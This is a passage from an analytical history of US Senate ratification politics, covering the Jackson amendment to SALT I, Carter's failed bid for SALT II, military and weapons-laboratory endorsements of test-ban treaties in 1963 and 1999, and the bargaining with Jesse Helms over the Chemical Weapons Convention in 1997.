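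Laird told reporters on 6 June that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused to fund the weapons. Nixon wanted the weapons too but thought Laird had been "too threatening". The Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant* records Nixon working out a safer position a few days later. He worried that explicitly linking the agreements to the weapons would start a fight with doves such as William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Secretary of State William Rogers worried instead that Jackson would hold up approval until he had seen the defence budget. They decided to say that the agreements and the weapons were each justified on their own.

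The same conversation covered a missile defence site around Washington, which the ABM Treaty allowed. Laird had guaranteed in writing that Congress would approve it. Rogers doubted it would pass, and Kissinger called insisting on it in the negotiations a "major mistake". Nixon still told them to say the country needed the site. They saw some use for it, for example against a Chinese attack, but a president who expects Congress to refuse a weapon gives up very little by asking for it.

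A much more serious consequence of needing the Joint Chiefs' support may have been the failure to ban multiple warheads. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, argues that Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban partly because Laird and the Chiefs would have demanded too much in return. Kissinger blamed the Soviets for the lack of serious talks, but Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, thought his own side had never been willing to negotiate seriously. Without a ban, the Soviets could put several accurate warheads on each of their very large missiles, and by the mid-1970s the Pentagon feared that these could destroy most of the American land-based force in a surprise attack. That fear became one of the main objections to SALT II.

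### The amendment

Jackson first proposed that the United States might abandon the Interim Agreement if the Soviets continued a huge build-up. He dropped this, and the administration backed a milder amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. In it, Congress "urges and requests" the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American "intercontinental strategic forces" to levels below the Soviet Union's. Congress also promised to support vigorous weapons research, according to Opinion Archives' *The Aftermath of SALT*.

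This language was not legally binding. It did not change the Interim Agreement, so the Soviets had nothing to accept or refuse, and Nixon gave up nothing he needed that year. A Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) points out that he did not give up much in principle either. A Pentagon spokesman was recommending "technological superiority" while the White House was endorsing equal numbers of weapons in the Senate debate.

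The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 to 35 on 14 September, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. Because the Senate had changed the resolution, the House had to vote again, and it agreed by 308 to 4, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*. Jackson's amendment, which set the standard that senators later applied to SALT II, needed only a simple majority. A treaty would have needed 61 of the 91 votes cast, five more than the amendment received.

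Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) that Jackson wanted wording nobody could easily oppose, so that he could later be the judge of whether a president had met it. His changing definition of equality helped, because a treaty could easily meet one version and fail another. On 3 August he asked for the United States and the Soviet Union to have the same number of land-based and submarine missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal launchers "taking into account of throw-weight", the payload a missile can carry. By September he was counting bombers as well.

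### Jackson's influence over the negotiators

Nixon also let Jackson influence who would negotiate the next treaty. Soon after Congress approved SALT I, the administration removed officials from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Kreps and colleagues call this a "purge" and say it was partly meant to placate hawks, though it also suited the White House. On 30 September, the day he signed the resolution, Nixon discussed the agency with Jackson and Kissinger. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* lists loyalty, ideology and Raymond Garthoff, a member of the SALT delegation, among the topics. A White House conversation in December covered Jackson's recommendations for the agency and the possibility of eliminating it, according to the Nixon Presidential Library and Museum's *Tape Subject Log*.

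These logs list subjects but not who proposed what, so they show that Jackson was consulted, not that he chose who would go. Some departures had other causes; Rogers, for example, was already expecting Smith to resign in June. Nixon's clearest favour to Jackson was letting him pick Lieutenant General Edward Rowny to represent the Joint Chiefs at the talks, which the Pentagon's history calls an "unusual privilege".

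### Judging SALT II by the amendment

When the new talks opened in November 1972, the Americans started from equal totals of missiles and bombers. Jackson continued to follow the details. Nixon wrote in his 1974 reply, *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*, that he had told the negotiators to consider numbers "taking account of throw weight", almost exactly the words Jackson had used on the Senate floor.

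The requirement for equal numbers ruled out some trades that might have been worthwhile. In August 1974 Kissinger asked the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, about letting the Soviets have more launchers if the United States could have more missiles with multiple warheads. Schlesinger rejected the idea because he thought extra warheads were of little use on small, inaccurate missiles. Even if he had liked it, the trade would not have satisfied the plainest reading of Jackson's amendment.

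Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, with a lower ceiling of 1,320 that covered missiles with multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The preamble mentioned "equality and equal security". Carter had done what Congress asked in numbers of launchers and bombers, but Soviet missiles could still carry far more weight, so the treaty did not satisfy anyone who also wanted equal throw-weight.

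Opponents used both of Nixon's promises against SALT II. The American Security Council, which campaigned for "peace through strength", made a film called *The SALT Syndrome* that was televised more than 500 times. American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) includes an excerpt in which the man who had chaired the Joint Chiefs in 1972 says he supported SALT I because of Nixon's firm commitment to new weapons. Another speaker complains that the government had since cancelled, delayed or stretched out every one of them, and a third says that SALT II failed Jackson's test. The complaint about weapons was exaggerated but had some basis, since Carter had cancelled the B-1.

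Jackson would probably have opposed SALT II even without his amendment. The amendment mattered more for other senators, who could say that Carter had fallen short of a standard Congress had set under a Republican president.

### Carter looks for an endorser

In November 1978 Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that the White House had to keep all its votes and win 20 of the 24 undecided senators. This implies that Carter had about 47 of the 67 votes he needed. Most senators had no time to master the subject. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, said that SALT "hurts your head", so "you look around for somebody you can trust".

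Most undecided senators did not see Carter as that person. He had called for eliminating nuclear weapons in his inaugural address, and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, admitted that cancelling the B-1 bomber had been "politically costly". In June 1979, days before the signing, Carter approved full development of the MX, a large land-based missile with multiple warheads, which addressed the fear of a Soviet first strike. Other concessions had won the Joint Chiefs' support by the time the Senate held hearings, but the military's support did not persuade enough senators.

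The administration first tried to win over Jackson by keeping his protégé, Rowny, on the delegation. But Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing and became an opponent who knew the talks well, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

The next candidate was Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Senate Republican leader, who had helped Carter pass the Panama Canal treaties and was planning to run for president in 1980. Two White House aides predicted in May that he would look for a way to support SALT while making the administration "pay a huge and well-publicized price". According to Papers Past's *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II*, Baker and Jackson both forecast that month that the Senate would amend the treaty, which would almost certainly have meant long new talks with Moscow. Baker came out against the treaty on 27 June. It isn't clear that any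 defence programme could have changed his mind, because he stood to gain from Carter's failure.

That left Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat. As early as January, White House officials had described him as perhaps one of the only senators who could "effectively counter Jackson", and by May they had noted that several other senators would follow his lead.

### Nunn's price

Nunn had some doubts about verification, but his main complaint was that Carter had neglected defence. As the hearings began, he said he could support the treaty in return for a substantially larger defence budget. Carter publicly resisted this on 27 July. On 2 August, Nunn and two colleagues asked in a letter for defence spending to grow by "at least 4 to 5 percent" a year after inflation, rather than the 3% Carter had proposed.

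Because growth compounds, a budget growing at 5% a year would be about 10% larger after five years than one growing at 3%, and a budget growing at 4% would be about 5% larger. Nunn was asking for more than the Pentagon had requested, at a time of high inflation. Carter also worried that he would appear to be buying votes. He partly gave way in early October and on 12 December announced an increase of around 4%.

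This was a real concession, unlike Nixon's promises. Carter later said that he hadn't particularly objected and that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion."

But it was not quite enough. On 17 December Nunn and 18 other senators, including five more Democrats, wrote to Carter about the "ongoing slippage" in America's military position. The signers made up more than half the number needed to block a treaty. The letter did not commit them to voting no, and Nunn still seemed to be leaning towards yes, but it suggests that many of them wanted more.

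### The risk of losing the left

Carter could not simply keep raising his offer, because some supporters of arms control disliked what he was offering. In March 1979 the Democrats George McGovern and William Proxmire and the Republican Mark Hatfield wrote to urge Carter not to violate the spirit of SALT by building up weapons the treaty didn't cover. They wrote months before Nunn named his figure.

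On Albright's count, Carter could lose only four of the 24 undecided senators and still win ratification. If McGovern, Hatfield and Proxmire had been among his 47 supporters and had defected, he would have needed 23 of the 24. Nunn's endorsement was probably worth many more than three votes, but each further increase in spending would have won over fewer hawks and upset more doves. The formal theory of the ratification premium omits this loss of support, because in its model extra spending costs the president money but never loses him votes.

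Nixon had faced the same problem in 1972, when he worried about Fulbright. He could manage it by keeping the weapons and the agreements officially separate. Carter could not do this as easily, because Nunn had publicly named the spending as the condition for his support.

### From Cuba to Afghanistan

At the end of August 1979, an argument inside the US government about a Soviet brigade in Cuba became public. The brigade had been there since the missile crisis of 1962, and officials disagreed about whether it was meant for combat. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist whose history of the treaty Kreps and colleagues rely on, writes that the affair ended SALT's momentum and delayed the hearings. It also made people wonder how well the United States could detect Soviet cheating if it had missed a brigade so close to its own shores.

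The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty in November by 9 to 6, one vote short of two thirds, though the committee might have been expected to be friendlier to it than most of the Senate. By then Iranian militants had taken American diplomats hostage in Tehran, which further weakened confidence in Carter. In December the Armed Services Committee released a report by Jackson condemning the treaty. Nunn voted against releasing it.

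The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December 1979. Congress had approved the Interim Agreement in *Public Law 92-448* (1972), which also endorsed a joint declaration in which both governments promised restraint and rejected efforts to gain "unilateral advantage". Many conservatives, and Carter's own national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had argued that arms control should depend on such restraint. After the invasion it was very hard to argue otherwise. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the majority leader, Robert Byrd, to postpone the debate on SALT II.

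### Would an August vote have succeeded?

Caldwell believes that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in "middle to late August", which would make the failure mostly bad luck. But Miller thinks Carter could not get the treaty through because domestic opposition was so strong.

The timing is a problem for Caldwell's argument. By mid-August Nunn had only just made his demand, and Carter had publicly resisted it. Carter did not begin to give way until October. An August vote would therefore have come before he had met Nunn's demand and secured the endorsement he needed, and with Jackson and Baker already against him. The Foreign Relations Committee would also have had to finish its work about three months early, and the treaty would have had to survive the amendments that Jackson and Baker were predicting.

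Miller's claim is too strong in the other direction. He gives no vote count, and at least one conservative opponent thought the treaty might pass, telling the Washington Post "I smell ratification" after Nunn opened the bargaining. Kreps and colleagues argue that approval was still plausible in November, after the brigade affair and the start of the hostage crisis, which would mean that August was not the last chance.

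An August vote would probably have failed unless Carter had met Nunn's demand at once. The treaty's best chance was a deal with Nunn in the summer and a vote in the early autumn, without the brigade affair in between. Even then Carter would have needed most of the undecided senators, so Kreps and colleagues' phrase "came close" may overstate the treaty's chances.

### The money and the limits afterwards

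Kreps and colleagues' model assumes that a treaty and its side payment either both take effect or both fail. Carter announced the spending increase before any vote, so it did not depend on the treaty passing. Defence spending kept rising after the treaty stalled, and rose faster under Ronald Reagan, who also revived the B-1. Hawkish senators got the larger budgets without having to accept SALT II.

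The treaty's limits also survived for a while. Carter said he would observe them if the Soviets did, and Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, largely continued this policy. Some of Reagan's supporters in Congress were furious. *Senators challenge president on SALT* (St. John, 1982) reported that four senators warned him in June 1982 about the constitutional risks of what critics called de facto ratification. They had a point, since a president who follows an unapproved treaty gets much of its effect without needing 67 votes, although the limits then last only as long as the president wants them to.

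In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations. According to the Aerospace Corporation, he did not expect much growth in American forces and said the United States would not deploy more long-range launchers or missile warheads than the Soviets unless the threat changed significantly. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it.

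## Endorsements from the military and the weapons laboratories

Presidents work hard to get the approval of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the armed services, though it is not always enough. Jimmy Carter had the Chiefs' support for SALT II and still could not find enough votes. For treaties that limit nuclear tests, presidents also want the approval of the directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that develop American warheads.

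Few senators can judge whether a warhead will still work in twenty years or whether a secret Russian test would matter, and much of the evidence is classified. The Joint Chiefs and the laboratory directors know the evidence and would share the blame if the weapons failed. Their support for arms control is also credible because they have little to gain from it. Miller points out that a treaty furthers the interests of few offices in the Pentagon.

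The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the weapons laboratories can bargain over their endorsements. Miller writes that presidents usually have to give critics inside the government something in return for their public support, as Nixon did in 1972. The Chiefs and the laboratories tend to ask for programmes they can defend as making the treaty safer and would want even without a treaty.

### The four safeguards of 1963

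John F. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground tests. According to Miller, Kennedy could not persuade the Chiefs to support a complete ban and did not think the Senate would approve one without them. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) attributes the gap to the failure of negotiators in Moscow to agree on how to monitor underground tests. Both obstacles were real, and the Chiefs would probably have rejected a monitoring system weak enough for the Soviet Union to accept.

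Kennedy was not sure of the Chiefs' support even for the limited ban. In a taped conversation on 9 July 1963, he said they could testify as they liked once he had presented his own case. But he feared that if they formally opposed the treaty, the news would leak while his negotiator, Averell Harriman, was in Moscow. "God we would be in a terrible shape," he said, according to *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording* (2007).

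A week later the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly told the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that a limited ban would be "militarily disadvantageous" and that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify it (*Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara*, 1963). They believed the Soviets led in very large bombs and could test secretly in the atmosphere or space. They also wanted more atmospheric tests to find out whether American missile silos would survive a nearby explosion.

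On 21 July McNamara suggested a paper on whether the treaty was in the national interest. John McCone, the director of the CIA, talked him out of it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). McCone expected the Chiefs to protest against the treaty whatever happened. He thought the paper would leak and make the administration seem to be checking the merits of a policy it had already endorsed.

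But on 12 August the Joint Chiefs of Staff came out in favour. In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they still conceded the Soviet lead in large bombs, but they now considered secret testing a fairly minor danger and gave much more weight to political gains, such as a deeper split between the Soviet Union and China. In July they had required a treaty to leave the United States testing underground and ready to resume atmospheric tests. They now treated these as things the government should do alongside the treaty, and they added that advantages elsewhere could make up for military drawbacks.

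They worried most that "a euphoria in the West" would make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defence, so they made their support conditional on four safeguards, none of which needed Soviet agreement. The Congressional Research Service traces what happened to each.

| Safeguard | What the Chiefs wanted | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Underground testing | A "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme | A Pentagon official said in 1971 that it had made the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles far more effective. The United States stopped testing in 1992. |
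| Laboratories | Modern facilities and research that would attract and keep good scientists | The laboratories survived the end of testing. In 1993 Congress gave them a new programme for maintaining warheads. |
| Readiness | The means to resume atmospheric tests promptly | This was expensive. President Ford reduced it to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress banned spending on it in 1993. |
| Detection | Better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear work | In 1990 the Senate made monitoring and intelligence two separate safeguards, when it approved two further limits on testing by 98 to 0. |

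The underground tests turned out to be the most valuable concession. The laboratories could learn a great deal from them, though nobody knew in 1963 how much. Miller concludes that the treaty protected the environment but did little to constrain the superpowers' weapons programmes. Senators who had hoped to slow the arms race got less than the treaty seemed to offer, partly because of the promises made to the Chiefs.

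### Kennedy's letter

On 9 September the Senate's two party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, suggested to Kennedy that he put his policy in writing. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, gave them eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" the next day. Four of these covered the safeguards. He also promised that:

- the treaty would not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, a point that former president Eisenhower had raised;
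- the United States would respond if anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty;
- East Germany's signature would not mean American recognition of its government;
- work on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, would continue.

Kennedy conceded very little in the letter. He wrote that his officials had already told the Senate's committees enough on these matters. The letter was also not part of the resolution of ratification, so Ford could later weaken the readiness safeguard on his own authority. But Dirksen, a Republican from Illinois, had received the assurances he asked for, and he read the letter to the Senate on 11 September. The Congressional Research Service considers the assurances instrumental in winning his support and, through him, the Senate's.

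William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate that every witness but one thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. The exception was Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller," Fulbright said, according to a page of the debate in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963).

The treaty passed by 80 to 19, and 14 of its supporters could have switched sides without defeating it, so the safeguards may not have been necessary. But open opposition from the Chiefs might well have turned more than 14 senators against the treaty.

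### Paying for a world without tests

By 1999 the United States had not tested a nuclear weapon for seven years. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have made the halt in testing permanent. When Bill Clinton decided in 1995 to seek a ban on even the smallest nuclear explosions, he announced six safeguards. Three, on laboratories, monitoring and intelligence, were much like those of 1963. He also promised to keep a basic ability to resume testing, and to be ready to withdraw from the treaty if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify that a crucial type of weapon was safe and reliable.

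The remaining safeguard replaced underground tests with the stockpile stewardship programme, under which the laboratories maintain warheads without exploding them. They inspect the weapons every year, replace ageing parts, and use experiments, computer simulations and old test data to judge whether a defect matters. Ellis (1999) reported in *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* that Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, compared the programme to a medical check-up. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, said it had cost $28 billion since 1992. It was then costing about $4.5 billion a year.

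Stewardship was partly a payment to the laboratories, which had lost one of their main activities and received giant lasers and some of the world's fastest computers. How much of this equipment they needed is disputed. Richard Garwin, a physicist who supported the treaty, told senators that a warhead remade to its original specifications would be as good as new. Daryl Kimball, who led a coalition campaigning for the treaty, argues in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that advanced simulation was useful but not essential. If they are right, part of the money did more to win the laboratories' goodwill than to keep warheads reliable.

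But the stewardship programme was badly timed as a way of buying votes, because Congress had set it up in 1993 and the laboratories did not need the treaty to get the money. They also kept the money after the treaty failed. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress spent $68.9 billion on stewardship from 1996 to 2008, slightly more than presidents requested. Carter's bargain with Sam Nunn had the same flaw.

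### What the laboratory directors said

The directors had endorsed the treaty by early 1998, but their doubts were also public. *Senate Hearing 105-267* includes letters from September 1997 in which two of them answered written questions about the treaty from Jon Kyl, who later organised the opposition to it.

On 7 October 1999, five days before the scheduled vote, the three directors testified to the Armed Services Committee alongside Richardson, who was confident about stewardship. The directors said the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that they could not guarantee success, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. John Browne of Los Alamos said that under the treaty the reliability of American weapons "cannot be taken for granted". The directors seemed to agree that they would know much more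 in five to ten years.

Paul Robinson of Sandia went further, saying the treaty should ban only tests large enough to detect, instead of setting what he called "an unverifiable zero". He also gave advice in case senators should "choose to ratify". His proposed change would have required renegotiating a treaty that more than 150 countries had signed.

Carl Levin then pressed them for a clear answer. They said they supported the treaty as long as Congress fully funded stewardship and the Senate adopted the six safeguards. In a joint statement the next day, they wrote that they were confident a "fully supported and sustained" programme could maintain the deterrent without tests.

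These statements are consistent, since an engineer can be confident of something without guaranteeing it, but opponents could easily use them against the treaty. The committee's chairman, John Warner of Virginia, said that you can replace a car's parts but won't know whether it starts until you turn the key. Another opponent quoted a New York Times headline, "Experts Say Test Ban Could Impair Nuclear Arms Safety", in the Congressional Record and called it a fair conclusion from the hearings.

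Kimball blames the laboratories' habit of stressing difficulties to get larger budgets. This is plausible because the directors asked for money and endorsed a treaty in the same testimony, and doubts about stewardship supported the request for money even though they weakened the case for the treaty. But he has no direct evidence of the directors' motives, and they may have been giving their honest opinion.

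By Kyl's count, 34 senators, enough to block the treaty, had already agreed to vote no by 14 September, so the hearing alone did not defeat it. But the hearing probably made it harder to win any of them back or to persuade undecided Republicans. By the end of the day after the hearing, Warner, Richard Lugar, Chuck Hagel and Pete Domenici had all come out against the treaty. Domenici represented New Mexico, home to two of the three laboratories.

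### Kyl's campaign and the twelve-day timetable

For two years Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused to hold hearings on the treaty until Clinton sent him unrelated agreements on missile defence and climate change. Supporters concentrated on getting a hearing. In the spring of 1999, Kyl and a few other conservatives quietly began collecting votes against the treaty, according to Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defence and of energy, helped Kyl lobby undecided Republicans. The Center for Security Policy, a conservative group, supplied arguments and organised a letter from 52 opponents.

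The Democrats didn't know about this. In September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up other business unless the Senate took up the treaty. When Democratic leaders met Clinton's national security adviser on 22 September, they decided that the Republican leader, Trent Lott, was unlikely to call a quick vote. A week later Lott offered one. The Democrats rejected his first offer but on 1 October accepted a vote as early as 12 October, because they expected the treaty would otherwise wait until at least 2001.

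The agreement allowed each party only one amendment to the resolution, which left almost no room to bargain over conditions. The Democrats used theirs to write the six safeguards into the resolution. Joseph Biden presented the amendment and explained that a condition could bind later presidents, while Clinton's announcement could not. The Senate accepted the amendment without objection. "We do not have any problems with the safeguards," said Helms, who was still determined to defeat the treaty.

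On paper, these safeguards were stronger than Kennedy's letter. But Kennedy wrote his letter at the request of a Republican leader, who could then tell his colleagues what he had obtained. Clinton's safeguards had been public for four years, and no undecided senator had promised a vote in return for them. Kimball notes that, unlike with earlier treaties, nobody negotiated over what else might satisfy the sceptics.

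### The failed postponement

Lott was willing to delay the vote if Clinton asked him to and promised not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton asked in writing on 11 October but would not make the promise. The next day, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay (Federation of American Scientists, *Letter signed by 62 Senators requesting a delay on consideration*, 1999). The letter named Warner and Lugar as opponents of the treaty and Biden and Daniel Patrick Moynihan as supporters. The Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, then offered not to seek a vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", and Lott tentatively agreed.

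But the Senate had scheduled the vote by unanimous consent, so it needed unanimous consent to change the date. Kyl, Helms, James Inhofe, Paul Coverdell and Bob Smith reportedly hurried to Lott's office to say they would refuse. Smith argued on the floor that a delay would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty.

The Democrats' only other option was a procedural vote that needed a simple majority. Lott did not free Republicans to support it, and it failed by 55 to 45 on party lines. At least 17 of the senators who had signed the letter therefore voted against the delay they had asked for. The Senate then rejected the treaty by 48 to 51.

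### What the Chiefs' support is worth

The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed both treaties on similar terms. General Henry Shelton, their chairman in 1999, testified that they supported ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty "with the safeguards package". The Senate rejected the treaty that October, so the Chiefs' endorsement is not enough to secure ratification.

It is harder to show that the Chiefs' support is necessary. Miller observes that the Chiefs have generally supported the agreements presidents reach, because presidents satisfy them during the negotiations. The Senate therefore rarely votes on a treaty that the Chiefs oppose. Kennedy gave up a complete test ban because he believed he needed their support, and Nixon and Carter both made concessions to keep it. All three were experienced politicians with good reason to count votes carefully, but none of them tested whether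 the Senate would approve a treaty without the Chiefs' support.

Other differences help explain the two results. Democrats held about two thirds of the Senate's seats in 1963 and only 45 in 1999, when many Republicans despised Clinton and had recently tried to remove him from office. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, no endorsement can save a treaty if the pivotal senator gains enough from the president's defeat. The 1963 treaty also let the laboratories keep testing underground, whereas under the 1999 treaty they would have had to rely permanently on a programme that Schlesinger said would take another ten years to finish.

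This may be why a cautious endorsement helped the treaty so much less than it helped the existing policy. After the vote, Warner said there was "no technical urgency" to resume testing, and other opponents also supported the moratorium, according to the State Department's International Information Programs. They seem to have trusted the laboratories only for the time being. Clinton's promise to withdraw if necessary was supposed to deal with this problem. But the Chiefs had warned in July 1963 that friendly governments would press a president to stay in a treaty even after a violation, and a worried senator could expect the same pressure if a warhead developed a fault.

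Endorsements from officers also did not replace the support of a trusted senator. Kennedy had Dirksen's support in 1963. In 1999 the obvious candidate was Lugar, a Republican with a long record of supporting arms control, but he opposed the treaty. Opponents put a text in the Congressional Record that called his decision the "kiss-of-death".

### Serving and retired officials

The Chiefs' support for the limited ban in 1963 meant something because they could have withheld it. Kennedy would not have worried about their verdict if he could have dictated it. Their July memorandum criticised the limited ban but judged it less risky than the complete ban under discussion, and when they endorsed the treaty they told senators about its military disadvantages. However, the president appoints the Chiefs, so a sceptical senator may suspect that they will endorse whatever he wants. Their shift that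 summer gives this suspicion some support, since they went from calling the limited ban disadvantageous to backing it in 27 days. A senator who saw only the August statement could not have known how much persuasion it had taken.

The laboratory directors are more independent of the president because they work for contractors such as the University of California. Their approval is therefore more convincing, but harder for an administration to control. In 1999, Richardson probably seemed to be selling the treaty because he was confident while the directors were cautious. The Obama administration got the directors' written approval of its weapons budget before the 2010 vote on New START.

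Retired officials do not need to please a president, and both sides recruited them in 1999. The Senate Armed Services Committee (1999) heard from Shelton and the defence secretary, William Cohen, on 6 October, then from Schlesinger, who opposed the treaty, and John Shalikashvili, a retired chairman of the Chiefs, who supported it. The same day Clinton held an event with serving Chiefs, retired officers and Nobel laureates.

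But retired officials may be out of date. Kimball complains that most of the former officials who opposed the treaty had left government before the end of the Cold War or the 1992 halt in testing, so they had no experience of maintaining weapons without tests. They also don't have to live with the consequences of their advice as serving commanders do. And because there are so many of them, each side can usually find some who agree with it. A senator who already wanted to vote no could cite Schlesinger, whose two former posts made him as impressive as any authority the White House could cite.

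## The Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997: twenty-eight conditions and a deal with Jesse Helms

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and lets international inspectors into military sites and commercial chemical plants. Ronald Reagan's administration wrote most of the inspection rules, George H. W. Bush signed the treaty in January 1993, and every chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff of the previous twenty years supported it. The United States was already destroying its own chemical weapons under a 1985 law. Even so, the Senate did not approve the treaty until 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. By then Bill Clinton had accepted 28 conditions and agreed to a reorganisation of the State Department that Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had long wanted.

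The most detailed account of the bargaining is *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* by Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997). All three worked at the Stimson Center, a research institute, and supported the treaty, so their judgements of its opponents are not neutral.

### The cancelled vote of 1996

Clinton missed his best chance to win approval for the treaty while Democrats still controlled the Senate. His administration spent ten months of 1993 settling whether the treaty let soldiers use tear gas, according to MIT Technology Review. It sent the treaty to the Senate that November but did little to get a vote in 1994. Republicans won the Senate in that year's elections, and Helms, who opposed the treaty, took over the committee that had to act on it.

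Helms also wanted to fold several independent foreign affairs agencies into the State Department. In December 1995 John Kerry negotiated with him over a bill to do this, and Helms agreed to let the treaty out of committee by the end of April 1996. Helms then proposed a resolution with more than twenty conditions, which would have delayed ratification indefinitely or broken the treaty. Richard Lugar and a mostly Democratic group offered a substitute. The committee adopted it 12 to 6 and sent the treaty to the full Senate 13 to 5, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996).

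Lugar's version had 7 conditions and 11 declarations, and the administration supported it. Clinton would have had little trouble accepting a condition that gave him 90 days after ratification to certify that American intelligence and the treaty's inspections could together verify compliance. He could also have easily accepted a declaration that the Senate expected the government to turn away inspectors who seemed likely to mishandle information.

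The Senate agreed to vote by 14 September 1996, less than two months before the presidential election. On 9 September Caspar Weinberger, a former secretary of defence, brought senators a list of more than fifty former Reagan and Bush officials who opposed the treaty. The White House sent the director of its arms control agency to answer him, although supporters had expected cabinet members. Two days later Bob Dole, who had left the Senate to run against Clinton, wrote to the new majority leader, Trent Lott, warning against "illusory" arms control and saying a treaty had to be "effectively verifiable and genuinely global". Helms and Jon Kyl said they had the votes to defeat the treaty, and the secretary of state asked Lott to withdraw it.

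Krepon and colleagues blame both parties. Republicans did not want to give Clinton a victory before the election, and Clinton's advisers, who were well ahead in the polls, avoided a fight over a treaty few voters had heard of. If Helms and Kyl had counted the votes correctly, calling off the vote saved the treaty. The delay also gave Helms another chance to set terms.

### A deadline that helped both sides

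On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th country to ratify the convention, so the treaty would take effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. A country that joined late would have no seat on the executive council, the treaty's main decision-making body, for at least a year. Its citizens could not work as inspectors, and its companies would face trade restrictions, which is one reason the chemical industry campaigned for ratification.

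The deadline made it harder for opponents to justify delay, but it also made Clinton more willing to make concessions as April approached. The treaty had gone back to Helms's committee when the new Congress began. When Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, asked Lott to schedule a vote, Lott replied that Clinton should first submit changes to two other treaties for the Senate's consent, one on missile defence and one on conventional forces in Europe. Helms made the same demand and also wanted the State Department reorganisation, reform of the United Nations and a law on national missile defence.

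Lott told the White House to deal with Helms. Berger suggested that the Arms Control Observer Group settle the remaining disputes, but Lott refused and appointed nine Republicans to negotiate instead. Most of them were hostile to the treaty or sceptical of it, and the nine did not include Lugar.

The White House opened the talks on 29 January with 12 conditions, many of them similar to Lugar's. Most of the senators present liked them, but Kyl did not and urged his colleagues to leave the details to their staff, many of whom firmly opposed the treaty. By mid-March, Helms had accepted eight conditions and the rest of the group had accepted 17. Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, then bargained with Helms separately, and by mid-April they had agreed on 23. On 17 April, negotiators settled the last disputes, over tear gas and search warrants, and Clinton announced 28 agreed conditions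 and five more that the Senate would decide by vote.

### What Helms got for letting the Senate vote

That afternoon, Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, announced that the Senate would vote by 24 April, and Clinton approved a plan to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the US Information Agency fully into the State Department. The Agency for International Development would give up some of its work, mainly administrative. A year earlier, Clinton had vetoed a bill, backed by Helms, that would have required him to abolish only one of the three agencies.

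As part of the deal, the White House therefore agreed to give up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose director, John Holum, had defended the treaty against Weinberger. In March, Holum had described the proposed exchange as letting supporters have "the golden egg" if Helms could "kill the goose". The White House also promised that any plan to pay overdue American contributions to the United Nations would need the approval of Helms's committee. It had already told Lott in March that it would submit the two treaty changes he wanted.

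Clinton denied the next day that the reorganisation and the treaty were linked. Berger was less insistent and told reporters, "If I were sitting where you were, I wouldn't believe it." Earlier events suggest that the two were linked. Kerry had obtained the treaty's release in 1995 while negotiating over the same reorganisation. In January 1997 Madeleine Albright, about to become secretary of state, pressed Helms on the treaty and told him she had an "open mind" about his reorganisation plan. Biden reportedly advised Clinton in February to give both Helms and Lott something they wanted. In March Lott wrote to Clinton that progress on the treaty was unlikely until the White House worked with Helms on matters including a reorganisation plan.

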